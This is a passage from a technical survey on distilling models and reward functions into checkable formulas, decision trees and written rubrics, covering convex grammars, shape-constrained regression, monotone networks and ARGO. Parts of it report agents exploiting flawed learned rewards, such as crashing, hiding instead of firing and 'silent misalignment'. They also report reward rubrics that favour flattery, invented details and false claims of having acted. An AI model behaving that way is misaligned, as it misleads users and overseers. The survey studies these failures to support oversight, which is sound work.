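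Guaranteeing that *φ* is convex, never negative, and zero at *A* = 0 is enough to guarantee that the model obeys the physical law. The graph of a convex function never goes below any of its tangents. The tangent at *A* has height *φ*(*A*) − *A* × *φ*′(*A*) at zero, and this cannot exceed *φ*(0), which is 0. So *A* × *φ*′(*A*) is at least *φ*(*A*), which is never negative.

The grammar has eight primitives, including powers |*A*|^*p* with *p* ≥ 1, several functions built from exponentials, and one that stays at zero until the force passes a threshold. Another is *δ*(√(1 + *A*²/*δ*²) − 1), a scaled and shifted version of the square root that DCP rejects. The grammar allows sums, positive multiples and four outer functions: *u*^*q* with *q* ≥ 1, *e*^*u* − 1, cosh(*u*) − 1 and ln(1 + *e*^*u*) − ln 2. The function cosh(*u*) is the average of *e*^*u* and *e*^(−*u*).

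This grammar can use powers and cosh as outer functions because they increase for positive inputs, and every inner formula is non-negative because every primitive is. A general convex grammar couldn't use them this way, since they don't increase everywhere. The grammar can't produce (*x*² − 1)², which has a hump at zero, because it can't build *x*² − 1, which is negative near zero. Structural induction then proves all three properties for every formula.

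The proof also depends on the constants. The production rules as printed allow the scale *a* in the primitive (*e*^(*aA*²) − 1)/*a* to be any nonzero number. With *a* = −1 the primitive becomes 1 − *e*^(−*A*²), which levels off and isn't convex. The paper's list of primitives requires *a* to be positive, and its optimiser keeps *a* from going negative, so the search is sound. But anyone who refits the constants of a finished formula, as Cranmer and colleagues did with theirs, would have to keep the same limits.

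To ensure that evolved formulas still follow the grammar, Califano and Ciambella store each candidate as a list of terms to be added together. Crossover moves a term from one formula into another. Mutation adds a newly generated term, removes one, or replaces one. Both operate only on whole terms, so the result is always a sum of valid terms. By induction, every candidate in every generation is convex. The program still discards formulas that are too long. In the setting for synthetic tests, this removed 62% of randomly generated starting formulas.

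### How well does the search find the right formula?

Califano and Ciambella first simulated materials whose potentials they knew. Two of the tests used nine noise settings, from none to high, with five runs at each.

| True potential | Runs | Noise | Runs that recovered the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½*A*² | 45 | nine settings | 30 exactly (66.7%), or 44 (97.8%) counting exponents within 0.05 of 2 |
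| ⅔\|*A*\|³ | 45 | nine settings | 42 (93.3%), counting exponents within 0.15 of 3 |
| ½(\|*A*\| − threshold)², zero below the threshold | 15 | none | 15 (100%) |

The paper's main reported result is an exact recovery rate above 90% under moderate noise. The cubic test supports this figure, but the quadratic test does so only if near misses are counted. Those misses hardly matter in practice. One run found a different form, 5(cosh(0.446*A*) − 1), but even that differs from the true potential by only about 3% at *A* = 1.5.

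A bigger limitation is that all three true potentials are multiples of single primitives. The search had to pick the right primitive from a list of eight and tune its constants, while rejecting the sums and compositions it could also have built. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that the method can recover a potential made of several parts.

The second set of tests used real measurements. Califano and Ciambella sheared pads of silicone rubber filled with iron powder, at four amplitudes and five frequencies, and ran the search ten times on the 20 recordings. All ten formulas fitted better than a standard linear model. Their errors were between 0.082 and 0.104 of the size of the stress, while the linear model's was 0.110. The best formula, which reduced the error by 25%, was essentially cosh(3.27 sinh²(4.65*A*)) − 1, where sinh(*u*) is half the difference between *e*^*u* and *e*^(−*u*).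 These errors were calculated on the same recordings used for fitting, so they don't measure how well the formulas predict new tests.

The ten runs also produced ten different formulas. One that fit less well is (ln cosh(5.08*A*))^1.32, with an error of 0.086. The driving forces in the experiment stayed below roughly 0.15 megapascals. At 1 megapascal, this formula gives a potential of about 7, while the best-fitting one gives a number with more than 3,800 digits. Both are convex and obey the second law. Convexity excludes impossible materials, but many possible ones remain, and the data don't determine which is right.

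### From a convex network to a convex formula

DiscoverDCP and the dissipation work fit formulas to data without a teacher network. Califano and Ciambella briefly suggest that their grammar could also extract formulas from trained networks, but they don't try it. Other researchers in the mechanics of materials have come closer to the full chain by training networks that are convex by construction and then turning them into formulas, but these networks describe materials and are not components of AI systems.

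In *Physics-constrained symbolic model discovery for polyconvex incompressible hyperelastic materials*, Bahmani and Sun (2024) studied the energy that rubber stores when stretched. They wanted this energy to be polyconvex, which means convex as a function of three separate inputs that describe how the deformation changes lengths, areas and volumes. Polyconvexity helps ensure that engineering simulations have a solution. Ordinary convexity would be too strict because it excludes buckling.

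Bahmani and Sun wrote the energy as *ψ*₁(*I*₁) + *ψ*₂(*I*₂), where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are two numbers that summarise the stretching. Since *I*₁ is a convex function of the changes in length, and *I*₂ is a convex function of the changes in area, the composition rule makes the energy polyconvex whenever *ψ*₁ and *ψ*₂ are convex and non-decreasing. They trained a small input-convex network for each of these two functions, with weights restricted to force a convex output. They also describe the networks as non-decreasing, but their proof covers only convexity. PySR then searched for a formula to match each network. Because each network had only one input, the searches were easy and took under three minutes on a laptop.

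PySR had no grammar to keep it to convex formulas, so the guarantee ended at the network. Bahmani and Sun checked the finished formulas by hand. For a classic set of measurements on vulcanised rubber, they obtained

0.1502*I*₁ + 0.0771*e*^(0.0665*I*₁) + 0.0035*I*₂ + a constant.

Every coefficient in the formula is positive, so a reader can confirm its shape at a glance. The formula explains at least 99% of the variation in each of three kinds of stretching test.

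A simulated composite was harder. The formula for *ψ*₁ was 0.06948*I*₁ + 0.0000018*I*₁⁴ + *e*^(−0.05967*I*₁). Bahmani and Sun conclude that the negative exponent makes it eventually decrease for very large *I*₁, which appears to be a mistake. The slope of the last term is −0.05967*e*^(−0.05967*I*₁), which shrinks towards zero as *I*₁ grows and never outweighs the 0.06948 from the first term, so the formula never decreases for positive *I*₁. The monotone grammar above would still have rejected it, because *e*^(−0.05967*I*₁) is a decreasing term. This mistake made an increasing formula look as if it would decrease, but the opposite mistake could have led to approval of a formula with the wrong shape.

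Checking formulas after the search can also reveal problems. In *Automated Data-Driven Discovery of Material Models Based on Symbolic Regression*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched for formulas describing human brain tissue and examined their polyconvexity afterwards. One of their three families of formulas may lose polyconvexity under large deformations. Bahmani and Sun write that restricting the search to convex, non-decreasing functions would be more rigorous, but that this approach needed further research.

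### Keeping the guarantee through both steps

In *Can KAN CANs?*, Thakolkaran, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept the guarantee by using a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, where each connection has its own learned curve with one input and the nodes only add. If every curve is convex and non-decreasing, the sum and composition rules guarantee that the whole network is too, just as they do for a grammar.

Each curve is a spline, a smooth curve that follows a row of control points. It is convex and non-decreasing if the steps in height from one control point to the next are never negative and never shrink. Heights of 0, 1, 3 and 6 meet this condition because the steps are 1, 2 and 3, while heights of 0, 2 and 3 fail because the step shrinks from 2 to 1. Beyond the last control points, the curve continues as a straight line, which preserves both properties. When Thakolkaran and colleagues removed these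 restrictions, the networks predicted less accurately and sometimes gave a material negative stiffness.

They then replaced each spline with a formula of the form *c* × *f*(*ax* + *b*) + *d*, where *a* and *c* cannot be negative and *f* comes from a library that contains only convex, non-decreasing functions. Each formula is therefore convex and non-decreasing, and so is the full expression built from them. No one has to check the final expression for these properties, however long it is.

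In *Inelastic Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Ji, Abdolazizi and colleagues (2026) extended the method to materials that dissipate energy. They trained one network for the stored energy and another for the dissipation potential, and tested them on synthetic data and two stretchy polymers. A dissipation potential should have its minimum at zero force, but their network only produces functions that never decrease. To correct this, they subtract the tangent at zero, which would turn *e*^*x* into *e*^*x* − 1 − *x*. The result is still convex, because subtracting a straight line doesn't affect convexity, and it is never negative, because a convex function never goes below its tangent.

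| | Network | Search for formulas | Finished formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahmani and Sun | Convex by construction | Unrestricted | No guarantee until someone checks it |
| Thakolkaran and colleagues | Convex and non-decreasing by construction | Library of convex, non-decreasing functions | Convex and non-decreasing by construction |
| Ji and colleagues | Convex by construction in the mechanical inputs, free in others such as temperature | Same kind of library for the convex curves | Convex in the mechanical inputs at any fixed temperature |

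In all three cases, the guarantee applies to the summary quantities that the network receives as inputs. Extending it to the material requires a further proof. Thakolkaran and colleagues show that their three inputs are polyconvex, so the energy is also polyconvex. Ji and colleagues use one stress quantity that is not a convex function of the stress, so their potential need not be convex in the stress. They prove separately that the energy loss is never negative.

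None of this guarantees that the formulas closely match the splines they replace. The method chooses each replacement curve to minimise the average squared error against its spline, which doesn't limit the largest error, and small errors in one layer feed into the next. A convex student can't exactly match a non-convex teacher, so using a convex teacher at least removes that source of error. Accuracy also depends on the sample of inputs used for fitting. Ji and colleagues' network runs step by step through time and stores only the values from the last step, so they have to run the entire dataset through it again before fitting the formulas. Otherwise the formulas have the right shape but don't reproduce the splines faithfully.

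## What other ways are there to secure the same property?

A grammar excludes formulas with the wrong shape before the search starts. Shape-constrained symbolic regression instead allows any expression, including differences and products, and uses derivatives to test the shape of each candidate. A formula never decreases in an input if its slope with respect to that input is nonnegative throughout the domain. For convexity in one input, the program checks that the second derivative is nonnegative.

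Computing a derivative is mechanical, but finding its minimum over a whole domain is often NP-hard for nonlinear formulas, so programs approximate it.

A function of several inputs can have a nonnegative second derivative in each input and still not be convex. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (Haider, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) defines convexity by these separate second derivatives, so it would count the product *x* × *y* as convex, since both are zero. But the product equals −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and 0 halfway between them, where a convex function could be at most −1. The paper's experiments mainly used monotonicity, which can be checked one input at a time.

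### Bounding the slope

Interval arithmetic replaces each input with its range and computes the range of the result. If *x* lies in [*a*, *b*] and *y* in [*c*, *d*], then *x* + *y* lies in [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*].

Suppose a search proposes *f*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² + *x* on [0, 1]. Its slope, 3*x*² − 2*x* + 1, is lowest at *x* = 1/3, where it equals 2/3, so *f* increases everywhere. But interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. It places 3*x*² in [0, 3] and −2*x* in [−2, 0], so its range for the slope is [−1, 4]. That range includes negative numbers, so the program cannot confirm that *f* increases and rejects the formula.

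The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of *x* as unrelated. A slope of −1 would require *x* to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. Splitting the domain reduces the error:

| Part of the domain | 3*x*² | −2*x* | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.75] | [−1, 0] | [0, 1.75] |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0.75, 1.6875] | [−1.5, −1] | [0.25, 1.6875] |
| [0.75, 1] | [1.6875, 3] | [−2, −1.5] | [0.6875, 2.5] |

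No lower bound is negative, so *f* never decreases. Splitting the interval into only two halves would not have been enough, because the lower bound over [0.5, 1] is −0.25. Rewriting the slope as 3(*x* − 1/3)² + 2/3 also works. Because *x* then appears only once, interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [2/3, 2], without splitting.

Splitting soon becomes expensive. Three pieces per input make nine boxes for two inputs and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

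Researchers call this kind of check pessimistic. If the check accepts a formula, the property holds throughout the stated domain, but the check may also reject formulas that have the property.

### Checking at sample points

An optimistic check computes the slope at a finite number of points and accepts the formula if none of the slopes is negative. Haider (2022) points out in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* that a formula that fails such a check is certainly invalid, but one that passes may still have a negative slope at a point that wasn't checked.

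The risk grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a formula breaks the rule in a region that spans a tenth of the range of each of six inputs. That region is a millionth of the domain, so a million random points would all miss it about 37% of the time. With twelve inputs, a million points would almost always miss it.

### Do the constraints improve accuracy?

In *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021) tested the pessimistic check on 19 known formulas from physics and engineering, each with and without noise, and on four real datasets. They ran each search 30 times on each of these 42 problems. Their main method gave the worst possible fitness to any candidate that failed the interval check.

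Searches without constraints rarely found valid formulas except on the easiest problems, while constrained searches usually did. But test error was more often lower without constraints, on 27 of the 42 problems for the standard search and on 32 for a version that also tuned constants. Kronberger and colleagues had expected better predictions with constraints, since the constraints add correct information. They suspected false rejections, slower convergence or a loss of variety among the candidates, but couldn't tell which caused the higher error. Checking the constraints also made both searches about five times slower.

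In their follow-up, Haider and colleagues used 13 physics formulas and much more noise. They also tried minimising each constraint violation separately, so the search could pass through invalid formulas on its way to valid ones. The table gives the percentage of final formulas that broke at least one constraint when checked on 100,000 sampled points. The noise level is the noise variance relative to the signal variance.

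| Noise | No constraints | Violators rejected | Violators rejected, constants tuned | Violations minimised (NSGA-II) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 63.0 | 0 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 85.0 | 0 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 100% | 93.6 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.6 |

The version that tuned constants did worse because it rescaled formulas after checking them.

Without noise, the best constrained method predicted better than the best unconstrained one on only 2 of the 13 problems, but it did so on 12, 9 and 10 of them as the noise increased. The comparison somewhat favours the constrained methods, because it included five of them and only three unconstrained ones. The difference between the best methods was not statistically significant.

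Results outside the training range were erratic. With 30% noise, constraints cut the standard search's error on one two-input function from 377% to 9%, but raised it on another from 96% to 288%. Always guessing the average would give an error of 100%.

Later work has mostly changed how the search handles constraints. Haider's 2022 study used NSGA-III, an algorithm designed for many objectives. NSGA-III was faster and slightly more accurate than NSGA-II on all nine problems reported, though the gain in accuracy wasn't significant. *Comparing optimistic and pessimistic constraint evaluation in shape-constrained symbolic regression* (Haider, De França and colleagues, 2022) found that sampling worked better outside the training range and interval arithmetic at high noise. *Comparing Constraint Evaluation Methods for Shape-Constrained Regression* (Haider, Bachinger and colleagues, 2025) gradually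 increases the penalty for violations so that the search can explore widely at first.

All these searches fit formulas to data, not to a trained network. The same methods would work on a network's recorded outputs, but those outputs contain no measurement noise, and constraints improved accuracy least on noiseless data. The main reason to use constraints in distillation is therefore the guarantee, though they may also improve accuracy.

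### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To check that *f* never decreases, we ask it for two inputs *x* < *y* with *f*(*x*) > *f*(*y*). For the formula above,

*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) = (*y* − *x*)(*x*² + *xy* + *y*² − *x* − *y* + 1).

The second bracket is always at least 2/3, so no such pair exists, and a solver can prove this without splitting the domain. For *x*³ − *x*² + 0.2*x*, the solver could return the counterexample *x* = 0.2 and *y* = 0.5, because the formula falls from 0.008 at 0.2 to −0.025 at 0.5.

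Błądek and Krawiec (2023), in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression With Formal Constraints*, use these counterexamples to guide the search. When a candidate fits the data well enough, their program sends it to the solver Z3. If Z3 finds a counterexample, the program adds it to the tests for later candidates. A stricter variant also uses Z3 to check whether each candidate satisfies each constraint, and counts the results towards fitness.

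The best version of the stricter variant met every constraint in 42% of runs on average, and its test error was significantly higher than that of Błądek and Krawiec's most accurate version. They checked the constraints at sampled points so that they could compare the results with those of methods whose models Z3 can't handle. The solver-guided search did better than conventional regression methods on monotonicity but worse on symmetry and output limits. The benchmarks had at most six inputs and no convexity constraints, although the solver's language can express such constraints. Z3 took about a tenth of the running time when it checked only candidates that passed every test, and up to nine-tenths in the stricter variant.

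Formulas could contain only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, because solvers do not fully support functions such as exponentials and logarithms. That rules out the braking cost 2*a*² + *e*^(1 − 2*a*) from the convex grammar. In *Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge*, Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2020) give this limit and the computation that solver queries require as reasons to check constraints on samples instead.

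### Networks with a fixed shape

A network can also have the property by construction. Each layer of an input convex network computes

*z*′ = max(*Wz* + *Ux* + *b*, 0),

where *x* is the original input, *z* is the previous layer's output, and *W*, *U* and *b* are learned weights. The weights in *W* cannot be negative, so the convex grammar's rules for sums, positive multiples and composition guarantee that every layer's output is convex in *x*. The weights in *U* can have either sign because a linear function is convex whatever its slope.

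For example, 3 max(0.5 − *a*, 0) + max(*a* − 0.5, 0) is a small input convex network that penalises weak braking three times as heavily as harsh braking.

A method with "convex" in its name may not produce convex formulas. *CONSOLE* (Li, Weng and Tong, 2022) searches for equations by using input convex networks to choose which symbols to connect. This makes each choice a convex problem, but the resulting equations need not be convex.

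The simplest way to make a network monotone is to keep all its weights non-negative and use activations (the functions applied at each unit) that never decrease. With the usual activation, max(*u*, 0), the network is also convex, so its slope can never fall and it could not represent the clearance reward 3 tanh(2*s*), which rises and then levels off. Older designs use S-shaped activations, but these limit the network's output to a fixed range and slow training.

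In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) show that alternating max(*u*, 0) with its mirror image, min(*u*, 0), solves this problem. For a clearance *s*, min(*s* − 1, 0) + 1 rises until *s* = 1 and then stays at 1. Applying max(*u*, 0) to the result replaces negative values with zero, which gives a ramp that is neither convex nor concave. They prove that three hidden layers are enough to match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points.

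Other methods train an ordinary network and only encourage the right shape. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes training with a second network that helps enforce the constraint. In a monotonicity test with one input, the method enforced the constraint at 200 points and was checked at 10,000, which could still miss violations between points. A solver can sometimes verify the trained network afterwards, but Sartor and colleagues warn that this can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

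Networks with built-in monotonicity can handle far larger problems than any of the formula searches. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) trained them as safety certificates for systems with up to 13,659 state variables. A non-decreasing function reaches its highest value over a box at the box's upper corner, so one evaluation there gives an upper bound for the whole box. The method requires the system itself to be monotone, as the warehouse robot is at a fixed braking force. If the robot is faster or closer to the shelf now, it will be no slower and no farther away at the next step than it would otherwise have been.

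### What does a formula add?

| Route | What acceptance shows | What it excludes | Cost of checking | Effect of more inputs | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Proof for every formula | Valid formulas its rules can't build | Almost none | The search grows rapidly | If short |
| Interval arithmetic | Proof over the stated domain | Valid formulas whose bounds are too wide | Running time rose two- to fivefold in Kronberger and colleagues' tests | The search grows, and splitting becomes expensive | If short |
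| Sampling | No violation found | No valid formulas | Depends on the number of points | Small violations become very hard to find | If short |
| Solver | Proof over the stated domain | Exponentials, logarithms and similar functions | 10% to 90% of running time in Błądek and Krawiec's tests | Proofs become much harder | If short |
| Convex or monotone network | Proof for every setting of the weights | Very little, if the network is large enough | None after training, but training can be harder | Can handle thousands | No |

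If an overseer needs only convexity or monotonicity, a network with the property built in is usually the best choice. It avoids the search for a formula and the loss of fidelity when a formula replaces the network.

Myhre argues that input convex networks remain black boxes, whereas people can inspect a convex formula and pass it to a standard convex solver. The solver advantage is smaller than it sounds, because minimising the output of the network described above is a linear program with one extra variable for each unit, and standard solvers handle linear programs well.

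Being able to inspect the reward function matters more, because a monotone reward network might still barely respond to clearance, or keep rewarding extra metres long after they stop mattering. A reader can see at once that 3 tanh(2*s) does neither and never exceeds 3. A plot would show nearly as much for a network with one or two inputs, and a formula with dozens of inputs may be too long to read. A formula is therefore most useful between these extremes, or when an overseer needs to prove a property that the network's design doesn't guarantee.

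## Can a reward model be replaced by something that can be read and checked?

The warehouse robot's reward model has only a few inputs, so a short formula or tree can cover them all. A chatbot's reward model takes a whole conversation as input, and its readable substitutes are written criteria that another language model applies. Most of the work on control tasks learns a readable reward directly from preferences, without a teacher model.

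### Reward trees

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learned rewards as decision trees. Each branching point compares one number, such as the distance to a goal, with a threshold, and each leaf holds a fixed reward. The tree therefore divides the space of states and actions into boxes. To score a run, we multiply the time spent in each box by that box's reward and add up the results.

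The training data are comparisons in which someone watches two runs and says how likely it is that the first is better. The algorithm first finds the run scores that best explain these answers. It then divides each run's score equally among the run's time steps, because the comparisons don't identify which steps contributed to it, and gives each box the average share of the steps inside it. It splits boxes where doing so most reduces the squared error, then prunes the tree using a penalty for each leaf.

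Bewley and Lecue tested reward trees on four simulated tasks with about 600 comparisons each, roughly an hour of human time. When a program made the comparisons using the task's true reward, agents trained on the trees matched agents trained on the true reward in two tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. When 62 people made the comparisons, the method worked for balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft but failed for a maze and a robot car.

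The car's tree shows what went wrong. Its first two splits sensibly rewarded getting close to the goal. Further down, it penalised leaving a corridor along the car's starting line, and within that corridor it rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most successful runs in the data had gone straight ahead, and the equal division of credit rewarded going straight as well. This is causal confusion, in which a reward favours something that accompanies success but doesn't cause it.

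A different failure appeared when one person gave feedback while the agent was learning. In the first spacecraft run, the reward stopped changing after 100 episodes, and at that point it favoured being near the ground at any speed. The agent kept optimising this reward and learned to crash. Spreading the same number of comparisons over more of the training produced a tree that penalised fast descent, and the landings became softer.

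Thresholds on single numbers don't work for images, where no one pixel means much. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023), Kalra and Brown replaced each threshold with a small calculation on the whole input that gives a probability of going left. The reward is then

*r*(*x*) = Σ *P*ₗ(*x*) *r*ₗ,

where *P*ₗ(*x*) is the probability of reaching leaf *l* and *r*ₗ is that leaf's reward. This function is smooth, so gradient descent can fit the whole tree to preferences. Afterwards, the user can keep the average over all leaves (the soft output) or take only the most likely leaf (the hard output), which is much easier to trace.

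Kalra and Brown's clearest result comes from CartPole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright without leaving its track. The true reward depended on both the pole's angle and the cart's position, but the learned tree, which had three branching points, depended almost entirely on the angle. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. A policy trained on the tree's hard output still got a perfect score of 200 from the normal starting position. When the cart started near the end of the track, such policies averaged 7.7, while those trained on the true reward averaged 172. A neural reward model trained on the same data had the same fault. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, and it was visible in the tree before any policy was trained.

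In the Atari game Beam Rider, the tree gave no reward for the yellow flash of a destroyed enemy, apparently because losing a life causes a similar flash. Agents trained on it learned to hide at the side of the screen without firing. Agents trained on a neural reward did the same, but nobody could have seen the fault beforehand because the neural reward was opaque.

Readable reward models led to worse results on the harder tasks. The table shows Kalra and Brown's results as percentages of the best possible return for grids of handwritten digits, and as game scores averaged over the middle half of results for Atari. For each game, it gives the better of two training variants.

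| Task | Tree, soft output | Tree, hard output | Neural reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–3 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0–9 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

Kalra and Brown suspect that hard outputs give the agent too little guidance while it learns. They also found the deeper tree for ten digits difficult to interpret. They leave distilling existing reward networks into trees for future work.

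### Rewriting a reward without changing the best policy

Hints about progress, called shaping, help an agent learn but make a reward harder to read. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write rewards as code. The resulting rewards were readable but sometimes too poorly shaped to train on. *GRACE* fixed this by instructing the model to add shaping terms.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, remove shaping from a trained reward model without changing which policies are better than others. Let *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in *s*′. Let *γ* be the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards the further away they are. For any function *Φ* of the state, called a potential, they define

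*r*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*).

Almost all the added terms cancel over a run. The first step adds *γΦ*(*s*₁) − *Φ*(*s*₀), and the second, after discounting, adds *γ*²*Φ*(*s*₂) − *γΦ*(*s*₁). The two *γΦ*(*s*₁) terms cancel, and so on down the run, until only −*Φ*(*s*₀) remains. In runs of fixed length, this requires the potential of the final state to be zero. The policy doesn't affect the starting state *s*₀, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The argument doesn't depend on how the environment behaves.

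Suppose the robot is three metres from its parking spot, moves one metre per step and gets a reward of 1 on arrival. With *γ* = 0.9, driving straight there earns 0.9² = 0.81. If *Φ* is minus the distance to the spot, the shaped rewards for the three steps are 1.2, 1.1 and 2, and their discounted total is 3.81. A robot that first waits for one step gets 0.729 under the original reward and 3.729 under the shaped one. Shaping raises both totals by 3, so waiting still lowers the robot's total by 0.081.

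Jenner and Gleave use shaping in reverse, to simplify a reward. They train a small network for *Φ* so that the rewritten reward is zero as often as possible, or changes as little as possible from one step to the next. On small grids, this recovered simple rewards from heavily shaped versions. Reward models learned from preferences remained noisy, and on the grids they were hard to understand even after preprocessing. Because potentials can remove shaping, Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably comes from real errors in the learned reward.

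Unlike distillation, this method preserves the optimal policies in principle, although a learning algorithm may still find a different policy because shaping affects how easily it learns. People can read plots of the rewritten reward, but it still contains the original network, plus a second network for *Φ*, so a verifier has at least as much to check as before.

### Rewards that depend on the past

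A tree that sees only the current state can't reward an agent for doing things in the right order. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) handles tasks where order matters by using a small finite-state machine to track progress. Each transition between the machine's states has a reward and a guard, which is a formula that the environment's state must satisfy. In the paper's example, a robot must visit one office, then another, then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10.

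The guards are written in linear real arithmetic, which allows conditions such as *d* < 0.5 but not the robot's braking condition, because that contains *v*². With this restriction, a solver can always decide whether a guard is satisfiable. It can also prove that a machine meets two requirements for validity, that it never allows two transitions to different states at once and that it has a transition for every possible input. Krug and Neider also prove that their training method reaches an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. If we treat the environment's state and the machine's state as one combined state, the reward no longer depends on the past.

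Their second algorithm learns the machine from the rewards it observes. It starts with a machine that has one internal state and compares the machine's rewards with the environment's. When they differ, it stores the run as a counterexample and builds a new machine that fits all the stored runs. This is close to distilling a black-box reward, but the machine is only known to match the environment on runs the agent has tried. The rewards also have to match exactly, which suits a task that gives rewards of 1, 2 or 10. The continuous, noisy output of a neural reward model would probably produce a mismatch in almost every run.

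### ARGO: copying a chatbot's reward model into a rubric

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to score well on it. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that distils such a reward model into a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading answers.

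The student here is a rubric together with a judge, a fixed language model that reads the rubric and two answers and decides which is better. For a prompt *x* with answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average of

KL( rm(*y*₁ > *y*₂ | *x*), llm(*y*₁ > *y*₂ | *x*, rubric) ).

The two arguments are the probabilities that the reward model and the judge assign to *y*₁ being better. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. If the reward model assigns 80% and the judge assigns 60%, the divergence is about 0.09. If the judge assigns 20% instead, it is about 0.83, so KL penalizes confident reversals much more than differences in confidence.

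ARGO trains another language model, the writer, to produce the rubrics in a loop. The writer proposes several rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs. A reinforcement learning update then makes high-scoring rubrics more likely. Finally, ARGO rewrites the writer's instructions using what worked in earlier attempts.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat, one for Population A, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and one for Population B, which consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. For Population A, a judge using the final rubrics chose the same response as the reward model on about 76% of pairs that ARGO had not trained on. Guessing would give 50%, and a judge with no rubric would presumably do better than that, so the rubrics account for only part of the agreement.

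Rubrics trained on people's original choices reached only about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives a cleaner signal because it smooths out noise in those choices. They don't say whether they scored both sets of rubrics against the same labels. If they scored both against the reward model's choices, the rubrics trained to match it had an obvious advantage. If they scored each set against the kind of label it was trained on, noise in the human choices would lower the score of the rubrics trained on them, however good those rubrics were.

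The rubrics were still informative. Population A's rubric listed concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also rewarded accepting the user's premise and using a confident tone, and penalised refusing to guess. A chatbot trained on that reward could learn to flatter users and invent details. Population B's rubric penalised invented specifics, menus of options and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. These differences don't come only from the people, since the two groups also saw different prompts and answers. A third reward model, for web pages, gave a higher score to a good-looking page with broken buttons.

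Population B's rubrics became more accurate during training but lost most of what could be checked mechanically, which is discouraging for an overseer who wants proofs. Early rubrics had explicit rules, such as capping the overall score at 3 if an answer cited an invented source. Later ones gave each criterion a percentage weight. The most accurate ones dropped most of the rules and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria.

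Sodhi and colleagues name two main limits. ARGO learns one rubric for each domain, which may be too coarse when, for example, sales reports and legal documents need different standards. It is also unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric would remove the behaviour from a chatbot trained on it.

### Rubrics that copy no reward model

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that learns criteria from scratch using preference data. For each pair of answers, a language model writes criteria meant to explain why one was preferred, tests whether a judge using them picks that answer, and revises them if not. The method then selects a small set of criteria that overlap as little as possible. After 70 pairs, it had about 60 criteria, grouped under five headings.

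With these criteria, the small language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. A neural reward model built on the same base scored 78.20% after training on 26 million pairs. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly compressible. But the criteria raised Qwen3-8B's score by only 6.5 points, so it must have scored about 74% without them. Most of its ability to recognize good answers was already in its weights, in a form nobody can read.

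Judges that use readable rubrics score lower on harder tests. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges that wrote their own rubrics, including Auto-Rubric, reached about 58% accuracy. Rubrics written by human experts raised accuracy by about 27 points, so a readable rubric can evidently omit the most important criteria.

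*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) computes its reward from a judge model's answers to 167 questions, without using preferences. Language models wrote the questions from the principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and fixed arithmetic combines the answers into a score between −1 and 1.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, 89 of which they used in their experiments. The model they were about to fine-tune scored each answer on every one of those 89 criteria, and also ranked the answers after reading the constitution. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the scores to the rankings, so this reward is learned afresh from an AI's preferences. For two of the three models tested, the reward's rankings agreed with those of existing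 neural reward models about as well as those reward models agreed with each other, but only on questions of helpfulness and harm.

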